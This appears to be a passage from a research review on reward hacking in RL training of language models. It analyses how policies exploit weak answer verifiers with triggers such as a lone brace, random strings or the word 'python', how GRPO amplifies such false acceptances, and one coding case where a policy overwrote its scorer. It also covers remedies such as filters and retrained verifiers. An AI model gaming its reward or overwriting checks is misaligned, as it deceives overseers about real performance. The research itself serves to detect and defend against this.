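All the verifiers so far stayed fixed while the policy changed. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes them exploitable. They compare rewards from rules alone, from a small frozen verifier, and from the same verifier updated throughout training. They report that updating the verifier produced better policies than either alternative on several mathematics benchmarks and reduced reward hacking. They highlight a 0.54% gain in average accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

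A gain of that size would not justify the added complexity of joint training. The main reason to train jointly is therefore to avoid the late failures that Hong and colleagues describe for fixed reward models and call potentially catastrophic.

Their verifier, VerifyRM, differs from those in the Huang experiments in ways that affect how far the result generalizes. The researchers collected 65,000 answers from 11 language models to problems from seven mathematics datasets. They had Math-Verify and Qwen3-4B, a small general model, label every answer, and kept the 58,700 on which the two agreed. To build VerifyRM, they replaced the part of a language model that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score. VerifyRM reads the question, the reference answer and the whole response, and returns a number between 0 and 1. It scored 89.42% on VerifyBench, which they report as the best result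 among reward models of its size.

Keeping only examples on which Math-Verify and Qwen3-4B agree gives clean data, but a correct answer that Math-Verify rejects is then dropped if Qwen3-4B accepts it, or kept with the wrong label if Qwen3-4B also rejects it. VerifyRM's training data therefore had no examples labelled correct that the rules couldn't already recognise, even though such answers are a reason developers want a model verifier.

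Continuous scores also let GRPO amplify small differences between wrong responses. When a binary verifier rejects all eight responses to a question, that question has no effect on the policy. But if VerifyRM scores seven wrong responses at 0.02 and an eighth, equally wrong, at 0.03, GRPO divides by the standard deviation and gives the eighth an advantage of √7, or about 2.6. A binary verifier would give the same advantage to the only correct response in a group of eight. On every question the policy cannot solve, GRPO therefore reinforces whatever raised the score by 0.01 as strongly as it would reinforce a lone correct answer. This would make a frozen scoring model easier to exploit than a frozen verifier with a yes-or-no output, and would leave more exploitation for joint training to correct. The effect follows from the formula, but the comparison among the three rewards does not isolate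 it.

At each step, Math-Verify finds a correct response from the policy, a separate language model rewrites it into a wrong one, and the verifier learns to score the original above the rewrite. Meanwhile, GRPO trains the policy using the verifier's current scores.

Gupta and Joshi describe a loosely related result in which a policy earned reward for its own certainty, with no reference answer. When the researchers froze the model that measured certainty, the policy exploited it near step 100. When they let the measure change along with the policy, the policy did not exploit it for 150 steps. But rewards of this kind collapsed in longer runs by other groups. It is hard to tell from runs of a few hundred steps whether updating a verifier prevents exploitation or only postpones it.

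### TinyV, xVerify and Multi-sub RM as rewards

Other groups have trained policies with compact verifiers and measured mainly whether the policy got better.

Xu and colleagues used TinyV after a rule-based checker, and Gupta and Joshi report that this gained 2.6 to 2.8 points over the checker alone. In the survey's tabulated comparison, the policy's accuracy rose from 51.82 to 54.46. The later version of the Huang study found a similar gain of 2.3 points for the hybrid with the untuned model. The two results come from different question sets, so their agreement is mildly reassuring about the size of the benefit. Gupta and Joshi also point out that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported. Its rewards may well have been sound, but we can't conclude that from the accuracy gain alone, because the exploited run in the Huang experiments also beat its rules-only baseline at its best checkpoint.

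Chen and colleagues replaced Math-Verify with xVerify as the reward and gained only 0.8 points, although xVerify is a far more accurate classifier. One likely reason is that policies learned to append an answer box that Math-Verify could read. This removed some of the false negatives that xVerify would otherwise have recovered, and it didn't reduce the policies' real ability. A model verifier's advantage on a fixed set of answers can therefore shrink once a policy adapts to the rule-based verifier.

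General-verifier has been used in training beyond its single run on DeepScaleR. Ma and colleagues trained their General-Reasoner models with it, without any rule-based checks before it, and Aggarwal and colleagues still included the 4- and 7-billion-parameter versions among their competitive baselines in 2026. A run that collapsed early would not have produced such models. But a released model is a chosen checkpoint, so it doesn't show what the policy would have learned with more training.

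Multi-sub RM is one of the more promising candidates because it accepted almost no fake answers on mathematics, and Su and colleagues built it to supply rewards. However, the Huang comparison did not include it, so it has not been tested with the policy, question set and number of training steps under which R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B failed. The evidence for choosing between it and xVerify is currently a probe result for Multi-sub RM and a probe result plus one monitored run for xVerify.

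### Verifier accuracy and the direction of training

Yan and colleagues, who built the human-labelled *VerifyBench*, also asked how accurate a judge has to be before training with it helps. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

It is a little surprising that training against an 81% accurate judge made the policy worse. If half the test answers are correct, the judge's false positive and false negative rates add up to 0.38, so a correct answer would earn 0.62 more than a wrong one on average, compared with 0.84 for a 92% accurate judge. With random errors, the policy should still improve under the 81% judge, only more slowly. The decline suggests that the weaker judges' errors followed a pattern that the policy could reproduce.

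Random errors cannot be ruled out entirely. In a study by Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) that the survey covers, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were flipped for 30% of the questions, which leaves a margin of 0.4. Qwen2.5-7B kept learning with 40% flipped, so a threshold found with one policy may not apply to another.

The harmful level of verifier accuracy also doesn't transfer well between verifiers. General-verifier scored 67.65% on VerifyBench in Zhao and colleagues' test, well under that level, but the policy trained with it in the Huang experiments improved from 39.8 to 57.8. General-verifier had an advantage there because Math-Verify settled most of the correct answers first, and because general-verifier checked short extracted answers, not whole solutions.

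The policy learned to exploit the hybrid that contained R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B even though it was highly accurate. The hybrid's precision and recall on DeepScaleR imply an accuracy of at least 95%, whatever the share of correct answers. That is well above the level at which judges helped in Yan and colleagues' experiment.

### Runs with newer policies

The policies above are mostly Qwen2.5 models, which is typical of the field. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Some 2026 work uses newer Qwen models, but with much larger verifiers.

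Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-4B and OctoThinker-8B-Long-Base on their 248,000 questions with complex mathematical answers. All four policies improved on the researchers' own benchmark of such questions, by 7% to 18% on average, with gains of about 18% for Qwen3-4B-Base and 10% for Qwen2.5-7B-Base. They also improved on ordinary competition problems and multiple-choice science questions. OpenAI's o3 marked the answers, so the scores do not depend on the verifier that supplied the reward.

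The best results came with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, and the researchers conclude that a strong verifier is crucial for this kind of data. The verifier in these runs was about 15 to 30 times the size of the policy, whereas verifiers are usually smaller than the policy. The runs show that newer policies can learn from a model verifier on answers that rules handle badly, but they do not show whether those policies would find the flaws in a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier sooner than Qwen2.5-7B did.

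The same paper has one result in favour of smaller judges. In a separate set of experiments, a language model ranked several responses against one another, and the ranking became the reward. Smaller judges trained on the policy's own responses produced better policies than GPT-OSS-120B used with only a prompt.

Other 2026 runs in the survey used small models as the source of reward, and they went badly. *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compared verifiers of 4 and 30 billion parameters. The policy trained with the smaller verifier reached a best reward of 0.704, against 0.871 with the larger. Gupta and Joshi classify the smaller verifier's run as a plateau, meaning that true performance stalled while the measured reward kept rising. The paper's title refers to random errors, which the policies tolerated well as long as the errors affected whole groups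 of responses alike.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes a steeper fall. The reward came from a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution without a reference answer. In the worst case, at 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 71.11% to 31.16%. Neither study tested a reference-based checker of short mathematics answers, so they are only analogous to the runs above. But in both, as on DeepScaleR, the reward still looked good after the policy had stopped improving.

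## Why a policy finds one verifier's flaw and misses another's

A policy learns to exploit a verifier's flaw only if it happens to produce an answer that triggers the flaw, the verifier accepts that answer, and the answer earns more than an honest attempt at the same question. In Huang and colleagues' probe, all four verifiers they later used in training accepted some fake answers, but the policy learned to exploit only one of the verifiers.

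### One false acceptance in a group of eight

If the policy samples eight responses to a question it cannot solve, and the verifier correctly rejects all eight, the question contributes nothing to the update.

Now suppose that one of the eight answers is a lone brace and the verifier accepts it. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or 0.331. The advantages are

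$$A_{\text{brace}} = \frac{1 - 0.125}{0.331} = +2.65, \qquad A_{\text{others}} = \frac{0 - 0.125}{0.331} = -0.38$$

The update makes the brace more probable and the seven genuine attempts less probable, even if one of them was nearly right. It reinforces the brace exactly as much as it would have reinforced a lone correct answer.

The same mistake matters less on an easier question. If four of the eight responses are correct and the verifier also accepts a brace, the brace and the four correct responses each have an advantage of √(3/5), or 0.77. That is less than a third of the brace's advantage on the unsolved question.

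### When a trigger pays

Verifiers rarely accept a trigger every time. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted 29.5% of the single symbols in the probe, so a policy that submits one usually gets no reward. Whether submitting the symbol is advantageous depends on the rewards for the other responses to the question.

Suppose the verifier accepts a trigger with probability q and each of the other seven responses in the group with probability p. If q equals p, all eight responses have the same expected advantage, which must be zero because the eight advantages always sum to zero. The trigger's expected advantage is positive if q is higher than p and negative if q is lower. If the verifier judges ordinary answers perfectly, p is the share of attempts that the policy gets right. A trigger that the verifier accepts 30% of the time therefore has a positive expected advantage only on questions that the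 policy solves less than 30% of the time.

| Share of attempts the policy gets right | Expected advantage of a trigger accepted 30% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0% | +0.79 |
| 10% | +0.47 |
| 30% | 0 |
| 50% | −0.37 |
| 90% | −1.40 |

The policy in Huang and colleagues' runs earned a reward on roughly half of its responses, so a trigger accepted 30% of the time would reduce the policy's reward if used on every question. A weak trigger therefore has to start on hard questions, and training on easy ones makes the policy use it less. As the policy improves, the trigger increases the reward on fewer questions.

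The 29.5% is also an average over a few symbols, each drawn at random. The verifier might accept an opening brace on most questions and a comma on almost none. The brace would earn reward on far more questions than the average suggests, so a developer who probes a verifier should record the rate for each symbol separately.

In a coding study that Gupta and Joshi review, the policy could overwrite the program that scored it. Its early attempts to do so failed and it went back to honest solutions, but later attempts succeeded. This happened most easily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward, as the break-even rule predicts.

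### How many chances the policy gets

By step 450, when the rewards diverged on DeepScaleR, the policy had submitted about 3.7 million answers. The rules had already accepted around half of them, but they never accept a trigger, so the policy could have tried one on the model in any response.

Huang and colleagues do not report how often the untrained policy wrote either trigger, so the starting frequencies here are invented. If the policy starts out writing a lone brace once in a million responses, it would submit about four by step 450, and at its average acceptance rate for symbols the verifier would accept one. At one in 100,000, the policy would submit 37 and the verifier would accept 11. Huang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so the policy could still write improbable words. The extraction program might also produce a lone brace when it reads a malformed answer box.

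The random string is easier to find than its length suggests if the verifier accepts many different strings of noise. The chance of writing any particular 200 characters is practically zero, but the policy then only has to degenerate into noise of some kind, and base models do this now and then.

A policy would have to write a convincing false justification as a whole sentence inside the answer box, where its training text almost always has a number or a formula. This may be why it never exploited general-verifier's tendency to accept invented justifications.

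A trigger's initial frequency also affects how fast it spreads. In the simplest model of a policy, each answer has its own score, which changes only when the policy samples that answer. The trigger's relative growth per step is then proportional to its frequency multiplied by its advantage, so a trigger that starts ten times as common begins to spread rapidly in about a tenth of the time. In a real network the answers share parameters, so updates to unrelated responses can also make a trigger more or less common.

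Once growth starts, it can be very fast. With Huang and colleagues' settings, training stopped pushing a token's probability up once it had risen 28% in a single step. At that pace, a one-token trigger would go from appearing in one response in a million to one in five in about 50 steps, and for roughly three quarters of that time it would appear in fewer than 1% of responses. This fits the sudden surge in the training reward.

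### Why random errors are less dangerous

If a verifier's errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether an answer is correct, its expected reward is

$$E[\text{reward}] = \text{FPR} + J \cdot c, \qquad J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. J is the gap in average reward between correct and wrong answers, 0.75 for the invented verifier in the first section. It scales the signal that a perfect verifier would give, and dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor.

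Gupta and Joshi describe a theoretical analysis, *Rate or Fate?* (Rad and colleagues, 2026), in which the policy learns at a rate proportional to J when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and collapses when J is negative. Experiments on writing code supported this, but the type of error also mattered. At a J of 0.3, policies scored 16.0 when most of the verifier's errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a clean verifier.

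J can stay well above zero while a policy exploits the verifier. Combined with Math-Verify, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted 97.3% of correct answers on DeepScaleR. Even if every wrong answer were a single symbol and the verifier accepted 29.5% of them, J would be 0.973 − 0.295, or about 0.68. By that measure, the policy should have learned steadily.

The trouble is that J compares a correct answer with a wrong one, and on a hard question the policy cannot simply choose to be correct. It can choose between an honest attempt, which succeeds with some probability s, and the trigger. The attempt earns FPR + sJ on average, so the trigger pays when

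$$s < \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

For the invented verifier and a trigger accepted 30% of the time, the threshold is 0.33. Raising the verifier's false negative rate from 0.20 to 0.40 would lower J to 0.55 and raise the threshold to 0.45. False negatives therefore make triggers more attractive, because they lower the reward for honest work. This might be one reason the rewards diverged earliest on WebInstruct-Verified, where the rules missed the most correct answers, but Huang and colleagues do not report how many of those answers the model verifier recovered.

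### Planted flaws with known triggers

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in an answer checker to test which ones a policy would exploit. The task was adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the true answer. They altered the checker so that it made a chosen kind of mistake. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, for 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and four responses per question.

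The figures below are the percentage of 500 new problems that the trained policy got right on one attempt.

| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts any wrong answer within 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
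| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered scores by three to six points. A checker that accepted every response containing the word "python" left both policies far worse than before training, even though hardly any responses contained the word at first. Judged by initial false positive rate, the second checker would have seemed less harmful.

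The rewarded word changed how the policies answered. With "Certainly", they began with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. With "python", they wrote code they could not run and made up its output. In one example, the made-up output was −33.054, but the correct answer was 79.637. Once every response contained the trigger, all the rewards were equal and the policies had nothing left to learn from.

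To measure this, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger as the average advantage, computed with the true reward, of the responses that contain it. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. They then planted about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, one per run with OLMo3-7B. Four of these phrases show the pattern.

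| Trigger | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt without answering |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | To use the phrase at each addition |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | To use the phrase in correct solutions |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | To solve the problems, without the phrase |

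"Reason step by" and "let me verify" have almost the same conditional advantage, but "reason step by", the more common phrase, destroyed the policy, while "let me verify" disappeared. Egashira and colleagues name conditional advantage and initial frequency as the two factors but do not multiply them. Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as damage that follows the product of the two, but that product does not rank the phrases by damage. It is positive for "add the first", which held the policy back at 0.72, and negative for "let me verify", which did almost no harm.

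When the checker accepted "python" only 50% of the time, the policies did not exploit it, and training was close to normal. At 80%, training was much slower, and the Qwen policy began to collapse but recovered after about step 100. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a conditional advantage that is too low. But the original definition of conditional advantage uses the true reward, so its value does not change with how often the checker accepts "python" and cannot explain the result.

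The break-even rule explains this better. The policies started out solving about 20% of the problems and would have reached about 90% with a clean checker. A trigger accepted half the time beats an honest attempt at first, but does worse once the policy solves more than half of the problems. A trigger accepted 80% of the time has much longer to spread before honest attempts overtake it. Egashira and colleagues did not test this explanation.

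Whether the policy ever writes the trigger also matters. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word "python" in training, so the flaw had no effect and the run looked like one with a perfect checker. Length was also hard to exploit. When the checker accepted wrong answers from responses of a certain length, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3, but it rose higher when that length was around 300, close to the length responses reached anyway.

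These experiments do not fully explain the brace in Huang and colleagues' run. A brace is always a wrong answer, so its conditional advantage is negative on any question the policy sometimes solves, and it was surely far rarer than 5% at the start. Triggers like that faded in the arithmetic runs. But those runs lasted at most 500 steps, or 128,000 responses, about one twenty-ninth of what Huang and colleagues' policy had produced by step 450. The policy could also learn to solve the arithmetic problems, whereas on a question it never solves, the brace's conditional advantage is zero, so honest training does not make the brace less likely.

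### How false acceptances reinforce themselves

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out mathematically when the share of wrong answers among accepted ones grows. They assume a fixed verifier with no false negatives and a policy that follows the average gradient exactly, with no luck in what it samples. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and w the share of those that are wrong. The growth rate of the log odds, ln(w/(1−w)), is

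$$p(1-p)\Big[(h-g)\cdot(g-n) + w\,\lVert h-g\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here g, h and n are the directions in which the policy's parameters move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers more probable, respectively. Moya and colleagues call the term with w in front hack bias. It is never negative, and it grows as wrong answers make up more of the accepted ones, so exploitation leads to more exploitation.

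The other term is called leakage. It is positive if learning to produce correct answers instead of rejected ones favours wrongly accepted answers even more. It can also be negative, in which case learning to answer correctly holds the exploit back. When a trigger is very rare, w is close to zero and leakage alone determines whether the trigger's share grows. This matches the arithmetic experiments, where learning correct solutions also made "add the first" more common, but not "let me verify".

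The training reward rises throughout in this model, so it doesn't show whether correctness is rising or falling. Suppose the acceptance rate p is 0.55 and the share of accepted answers that are wrong, w, is 0.10. If p rises by one point and w stays the same, correct answers gain about 0.9 points. But if w also rises by more than about 1.6 points, the policy gives fewer correct answers than before, with a higher reward.

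Moya and colleagues also prove that a monitor with access only to the prompts, responses and verdicts cannot reliably detect wrongly accepted answers. However long the log is, it would look the same if all the accepted answers were correct. The proof concerns guarantees that must hold under every possible definition of correctness. A developer who sees in the log that a lone brace was accepted for 0.3 knows that it is wrong, but that knowledge does not come from the verifier. The warning signs in the previous sections, such as one answer string earning rewards across many questions, also rely on outside knowledge.

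The theory leaves out sampling, a serious omission for rare triggers. A trigger with a probability of one in a billion contributes to an exact average at every step, but in a real run the policy would probably never write it.

### Degraded verifiers with an exact reference

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* studies a task far from answer checking. A 4-billion-parameter policy explains why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request, and must cite the features of the request that decided the outcome. A program can compute these features exactly, so the researchers could train the policy against a deliberately worsened verifier and still know the true reward for every response.

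The policy exploited verifiers that gave too much credit for something it could easily do. One verifier checked whether the cited features were enough to justify the decision, but ignored superfluous ones. The policy learned to cite about eight features when three were enough. The verifier's reward reached 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.871. Citing extra features was easy to learn because the policy already cited five or six per explanation before training.

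The other verifiers failed in milder ways or not at all. One that checked only the allow-or-block decision soon rewarded every response, leaving no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps. Random noise diluted the signal. A language model acting as judge did no harm, so a model verifier is not necessarily exploitable.

The researchers could predict the type of failure before training by measuring selection error, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. They also checked whether the verifier's scores were too high or too low on average. The types of failure replicated across their set-ups, but the size of the damage did not.

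For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the selection error over pairs of correct and wrong answers is (1 − J)/2, where J = 1 − FNR − FPR. Selection error therefore adds no information beyond J for an answer checker, and its value depends on which wrong answers the audit includes. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B would do very well on ordinary wrong answers, but its selection error on single symbols would be 0.16. In the access-control task, the researchers could build every type of bad explanation in advance because the list of features is fixed. An audit of an answer checker can't cover every type of wrong answer, because the range that a policy might put in an answer box is unlimited.

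### Explanations for the divided record

Four explanations could account for the difference between the verifiers in Huang and colleagues' runs. The table lists each verifier's properties alongside the outcomes. The acceptance rates come from the probe.

| Verifier | Fine-tuned to check answers | Reasons before verdict | Accepts a single symbol | Accepts a random string | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
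| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Yes | Yes | 29.5% | 10.6% | Exploited on three of three question sets |
| Its untuned base | No | Yes | 23.6% | 20.8% | Held in one run |
| general-verifier | Yes | Yes | 5.9% | 18.1% | Held on three of three |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | Yes | No | 0.2% | 0.0% | Held in one run |

Fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because general-verifier and xVerify were also fine-tuned and were not exploited. The case for blaming it rests on the comparison with the untuned base, where the evidence is thin. Exploitation in three runs out of three is compatible with a true rate as low as 37% per run, since that rate would produce the same result 5% of the time. If the untuned base had the same rate, it would still go unexploited in a single run 63% of the time.

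The contrast with general-verifier is better supported. Huang and colleagues mark only the runs with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B as hacked on Skywork-OR1 and WebInstruct-Verified too. If the two verifiers were equally exploitable and three of the six runs failed by chance, all three failures would be R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B runs one time in 20. General-verifier did have an advantage on WebInstruct-Verified, because Ma and colleagues had trained it on answers to questions from that dataset.

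**Reasoning before the verdict.** Huang and colleagues favour the explanation that xVerify succeeds because it doesn't reason before its verdict. They argue that an answer can steer written reasoning, and suggest that training on a bare yes or no teaches a model to ignore superficial features. But two of the three verifiers that reason before their verdict also held up, and some verdict-only judges have failed, including the one in Li and colleagues' *AdvJudge-Zero* runs. Gupta and Joshi review a study of open-ended tasks in which policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size.

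xVerify-3B-Ia also differs from R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B in size and training data. Size is probably not what made it resistant, because the 0.5-billion-parameter xVerify did just as well in the probe. That still leaves the training data and the form of output tangled together.

**Narrow training data.** R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B was trained only on one model's real attempts at 1,000 questions. The verifiers trained on broader data resisted exploitation, which fits this explanation. Narrow data does not as easily explain why the untuned base model, which had no training in answer checking, did better than this verifier. Fine-tuning only on plausible answers may have weakened a general tendency to reject nonsense. The probe supports this for symbols and fake system messages, but the verifier accepted random strings half as often after fine-tuning, and the policy used random strings anyway.

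Huang and colleagues suggest that the untuned base verifier was not exploited, despite its poor results in the probe, because the policy was too weak to find the trigger. But the same policy wrote braces and random strings when it trained with the fine-tuned verifier, so "weak" can hardly mean unable. It can only mean that the policy did not happen to produce enough accepted triggers in that run.

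The kind of text a policy tends to write may matter more than its strength. In a coding study that Gupta and Joshi cover, researchers first trained six policies on examples of which 1.2% contained hacking. Two of them, both Qwen models, were hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, hacked little or not at all. A stronger policy might also gain less from weak triggers, because it solves more questions honestly. On the other hand, it might write the persuasive justifications that Qwen2.5-7B never tried. Huang and colleagues' warning about stronger policies is therefore reasonable for long triggers, but less clearly so for a single brace.

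The acceptance rate for single symbols accounts for the differences among the four verifiers better than any of these explanations does. The policy exploited the verifier that accepted the most single symbols but not the two that accepted few. Only the untuned base model doesn't fit this pattern, possibly because of its prompt.

### The prompts differed too

In the accuracy test, the untuned models' prompt left out the question and told them to reject nonsense such as random strings, while the fine-tuned verifiers' prompt included the question and gave no such instruction. If the training runs used these prompts, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B and its base differed in their prompts as well as in fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may not explain their different outcomes.

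Two pieces of evidence suggest that they did. The published examples of hacking include the full input to R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which contains the question but not the instruction. An online copy of the README for the researchers' code, *RL Verifier Robustness*, also gives example training commands that use the prompt without the question for the untuned base and the prompt with the question for the fine-tuned verifier, though the actual runs may have used different commands.

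The prompt could have protected the untuned base in two ways. It explicitly tells the verifier to reject random strings, one of the policy's two triggers. It also leaves out the question, a change that made larger general models much harder to fool in Zhao and colleagues' tests. However, the question does not appear to have caused the published failures. The verifier misread a brace as a set containing 0.3, which it could have done without the question, rather than solving the sum and approving its own result.

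It is unclear how much the prompt matters, because the one used in the probe is not specified in the paper. If the probe gave the untuned base its usual prompt, then the base accepted 20.8% of random strings despite the instruction to reject them, and the prompt gave little protection. If the probe used the prompt with the question for every model, the base may have been far harder to fool in training than its probe results suggest, and the prompt could explain why the policy did not exploit it.

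General-verifier and xVerify also received the question and were not exploited, so giving a verifier the question is not enough to make it exploitable. But neither accepted many single symbols in the first place.

Running the probe on both 1.5-billion-parameter verifiers with both prompts would settle much of this. It takes about 24,500 verdicts, roughly three times what the policy generates in a single training step. If the untuned base accepts many more symbols with the question in its prompt, two further training runs would be worthwhile, one for each verifier with the other's prompt. Each would take around three days on 32 processors, and several seeds of each would be better because chance can change the result of a single run.

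## Preventing and repairing exploitation

Few of the proposed remedies have strong evidence behind them. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives inside reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. Several of the simplest remedies have been tested only on fixed sets of answers. These are still worth trying first, because a developer can rerun a probe in minutes to see whether they help, while the more elaborate remedies change the training run.

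### Filters in front of the model

A filter is a short program that rejects some answers before they reach the model verifier. In a hybrid verifier, it fits best between the rules and the model. A lone symbol such as ">" is occasionally the correct answer, and this order lets the rules match it with the reference before the filter can reject it.

A filter that rejects any answer without a letter or digit removes blank answers, punctuation marks and single brackets. It should ignore LaTeX layout commands, since the letters in a stray "\left(" would otherwise let it pass.

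A limit on answer length rules out long meaningless strings. The string that Huang and colleagues published had roughly 200 characters, while the reference answer had seven. A hypothetical limit of ten times the reference's length plus 50 characters would have been 120 characters in that case. For the reference "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr", it would be 250, which leaves room for an answer written as a sentence. A policy could still write shorter noise. The probe used strings of 1,000 characters, so a developer should also test random strings just under the limit.

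Rejecting everything a parser cannot read is riskier, because the model verifier's purpose is to judge answers that the rules cannot parse. Xu and colleagues found that answers in ordinary language were the most common cause of the rules' false negatives, and a strict parser would reject them again. It is safer to reject an unparseable answer only when the extraction program finds nothing or the brackets do not match. Mismatched brackets can also mean that the extraction program cut off a correct answer, so someone should read a few of these rejections.

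The evidence for filters is indirect. In Li and colleagues' *AdvJudge-Zero* runs, 88% of the false positives were empty outputs, which the simplest filter would have caught. That filter would also have caught the brace in Huang and colleagues' run, and a length limit could have caught the random string. The openers in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run contain letters and would have passed both checks, but requiring a boxed answer would have stopped them.

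The closest test inside reinforcement learning comes from the logic puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, where the original checker compared only predicted labels. Gupta and Joshi report that a stricter checker, which required a solution to hold on logically equivalent versions of a puzzle, kept the gap between training reward and true performance near zero. A program could close that loophole completely because the loophole could be described exactly, unlike the range of nonsense that a policy might put in an answer box.

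Filtering out single symbols, random characters and repeated words also does little to improve a verifier's overall probe results. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B still accepted an average of 19.9% across the other ten types of fake answer, slightly more than its average over all 13. The filter helps because it removes the triggers that a policy is most likely to find by chance. Single approving words still pass the filter, and the verifier accepted 11.5% of them.

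Better rules also help, because the model doesn't have to judge the correct answers they accept. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared verifiers on 750 responses to 250 problems that Xu and colleagues had selected as hard to verify. The VERL library's wrapper around Math-Verify accepted 68.4% of correct answers and no wrong ones, while Math-Verify's own functions accepted only 38.6% of correct answers. General-verifier, used alone, accepted 49.5% of correct answers and 6.3% of wrong ones, so it did worse than the VERL wrapper on both counts. On a dataset like this one, changing the configuration of the rule-based verifier might recover more correct answers than adding a model, without any new false positives.

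### A verifier that outputs only a verdict

If a released model such as xVerify suits the task, replacing a verifier that reasons with one that outputs only its verdict takes almost no effort and reduces the compute needed for checking. Huang and colleagues recommend verdict-only verifiers whenever training needs a model to check answers, and they found no exploitation in their single monitored run with xVerify-3B-Ia. However, the judge in the *AdvJudge-Zero* runs also output only a verdict, and policies collapsed against it, so this format does not guarantee protection against exploitation.

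A verdict-only model has the practical advantage that a developer can raise the probability of "correct" an answer needs to earn a reward. Tao and colleagues show the effect of raising a threshold with AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that scores each response without a reference answer. Raising the score threshold from 1 to 7 cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 46.4% to 18.1%, but also cut the share of correct answers accepted from 91.7% to 62.4%. Losing correct answers this way matters less in a hybrid, because the rules still accept most of the correct answers.

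A higher threshold helps against a trigger only if the verifier is less confident about the trigger than about real answers. Developers can check this by recording the verifier's probability for each fake answer in the probe, as well as its verdict.

Another option is to require two verifiers to agree. If their errors were independent, two verifiers that each accept 10% of fake answers would both accept 1%, but different models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a method of combining judges that accounts for these shared errors and neutralised two known triggers. They also describe another study, in which combining judges closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Neither study trained a policy with the combined verdict.

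### A prompt without the question

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, deleting the question from the verifier's prompt, a one-line change, greatly reduced the acceptance of fake responses on mathematics datasets. It also worked on one of the two general-knowledge datasets, Multi-subject RLVR, where the average acceptance rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 9.0% to 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter one. On the other, NaturalReasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 15.2% to 2.3%, but the 72-billion-parameter model still accepted about half of the fake responses.

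Zhao and colleagues warn that a verifier often needs the question to check answers in general reasoning. This is also true of some mathematics, as in the earlier example of an angle given in degrees when the reference is in radians. If the reference is just 3 and the policy answers "180 minutes", the verifier can confirm the match only if it has the question, which asked for hours.

A developer could deal with many of these cases by rewriting the references once, before training, so that each one makes sense alone. For example, the developer could replace "3" with "3 hours", or add the option's text next to its letter for a multiple-choice question. Questions that still need their context could keep the longer prompt. No study discussed here has tried this.

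Zhao and colleagues' results come from fixed responses. Huang and colleagues' run with the untuned verifier, whose prompt probably left out the question, comes closest to a test during reinforcement learning.

### Master-RM: training on empty openings

If the probe still finds weaknesses, the next step is to retrain the verifier on examples of what it should reject. Zhao and colleagues did this with Master-RM, which differs from an existing verifier only in its extra training data. They started from the 160,000 examples that Su and colleagues used to train Multi-sub RM. Each example contains a question, a reference answer, a model's response and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

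They built the additional examples in four steps.

1. They sampled 20,000 of the 160,000 examples at random.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, answered each question again, reasoning step by step.
3. They kept only the first sentence of each new response. It typically restates the task, for example by announcing that "we need to find the sets A and B", and gives no result.
4. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong and checked that none matched the ten triggers in their probe.

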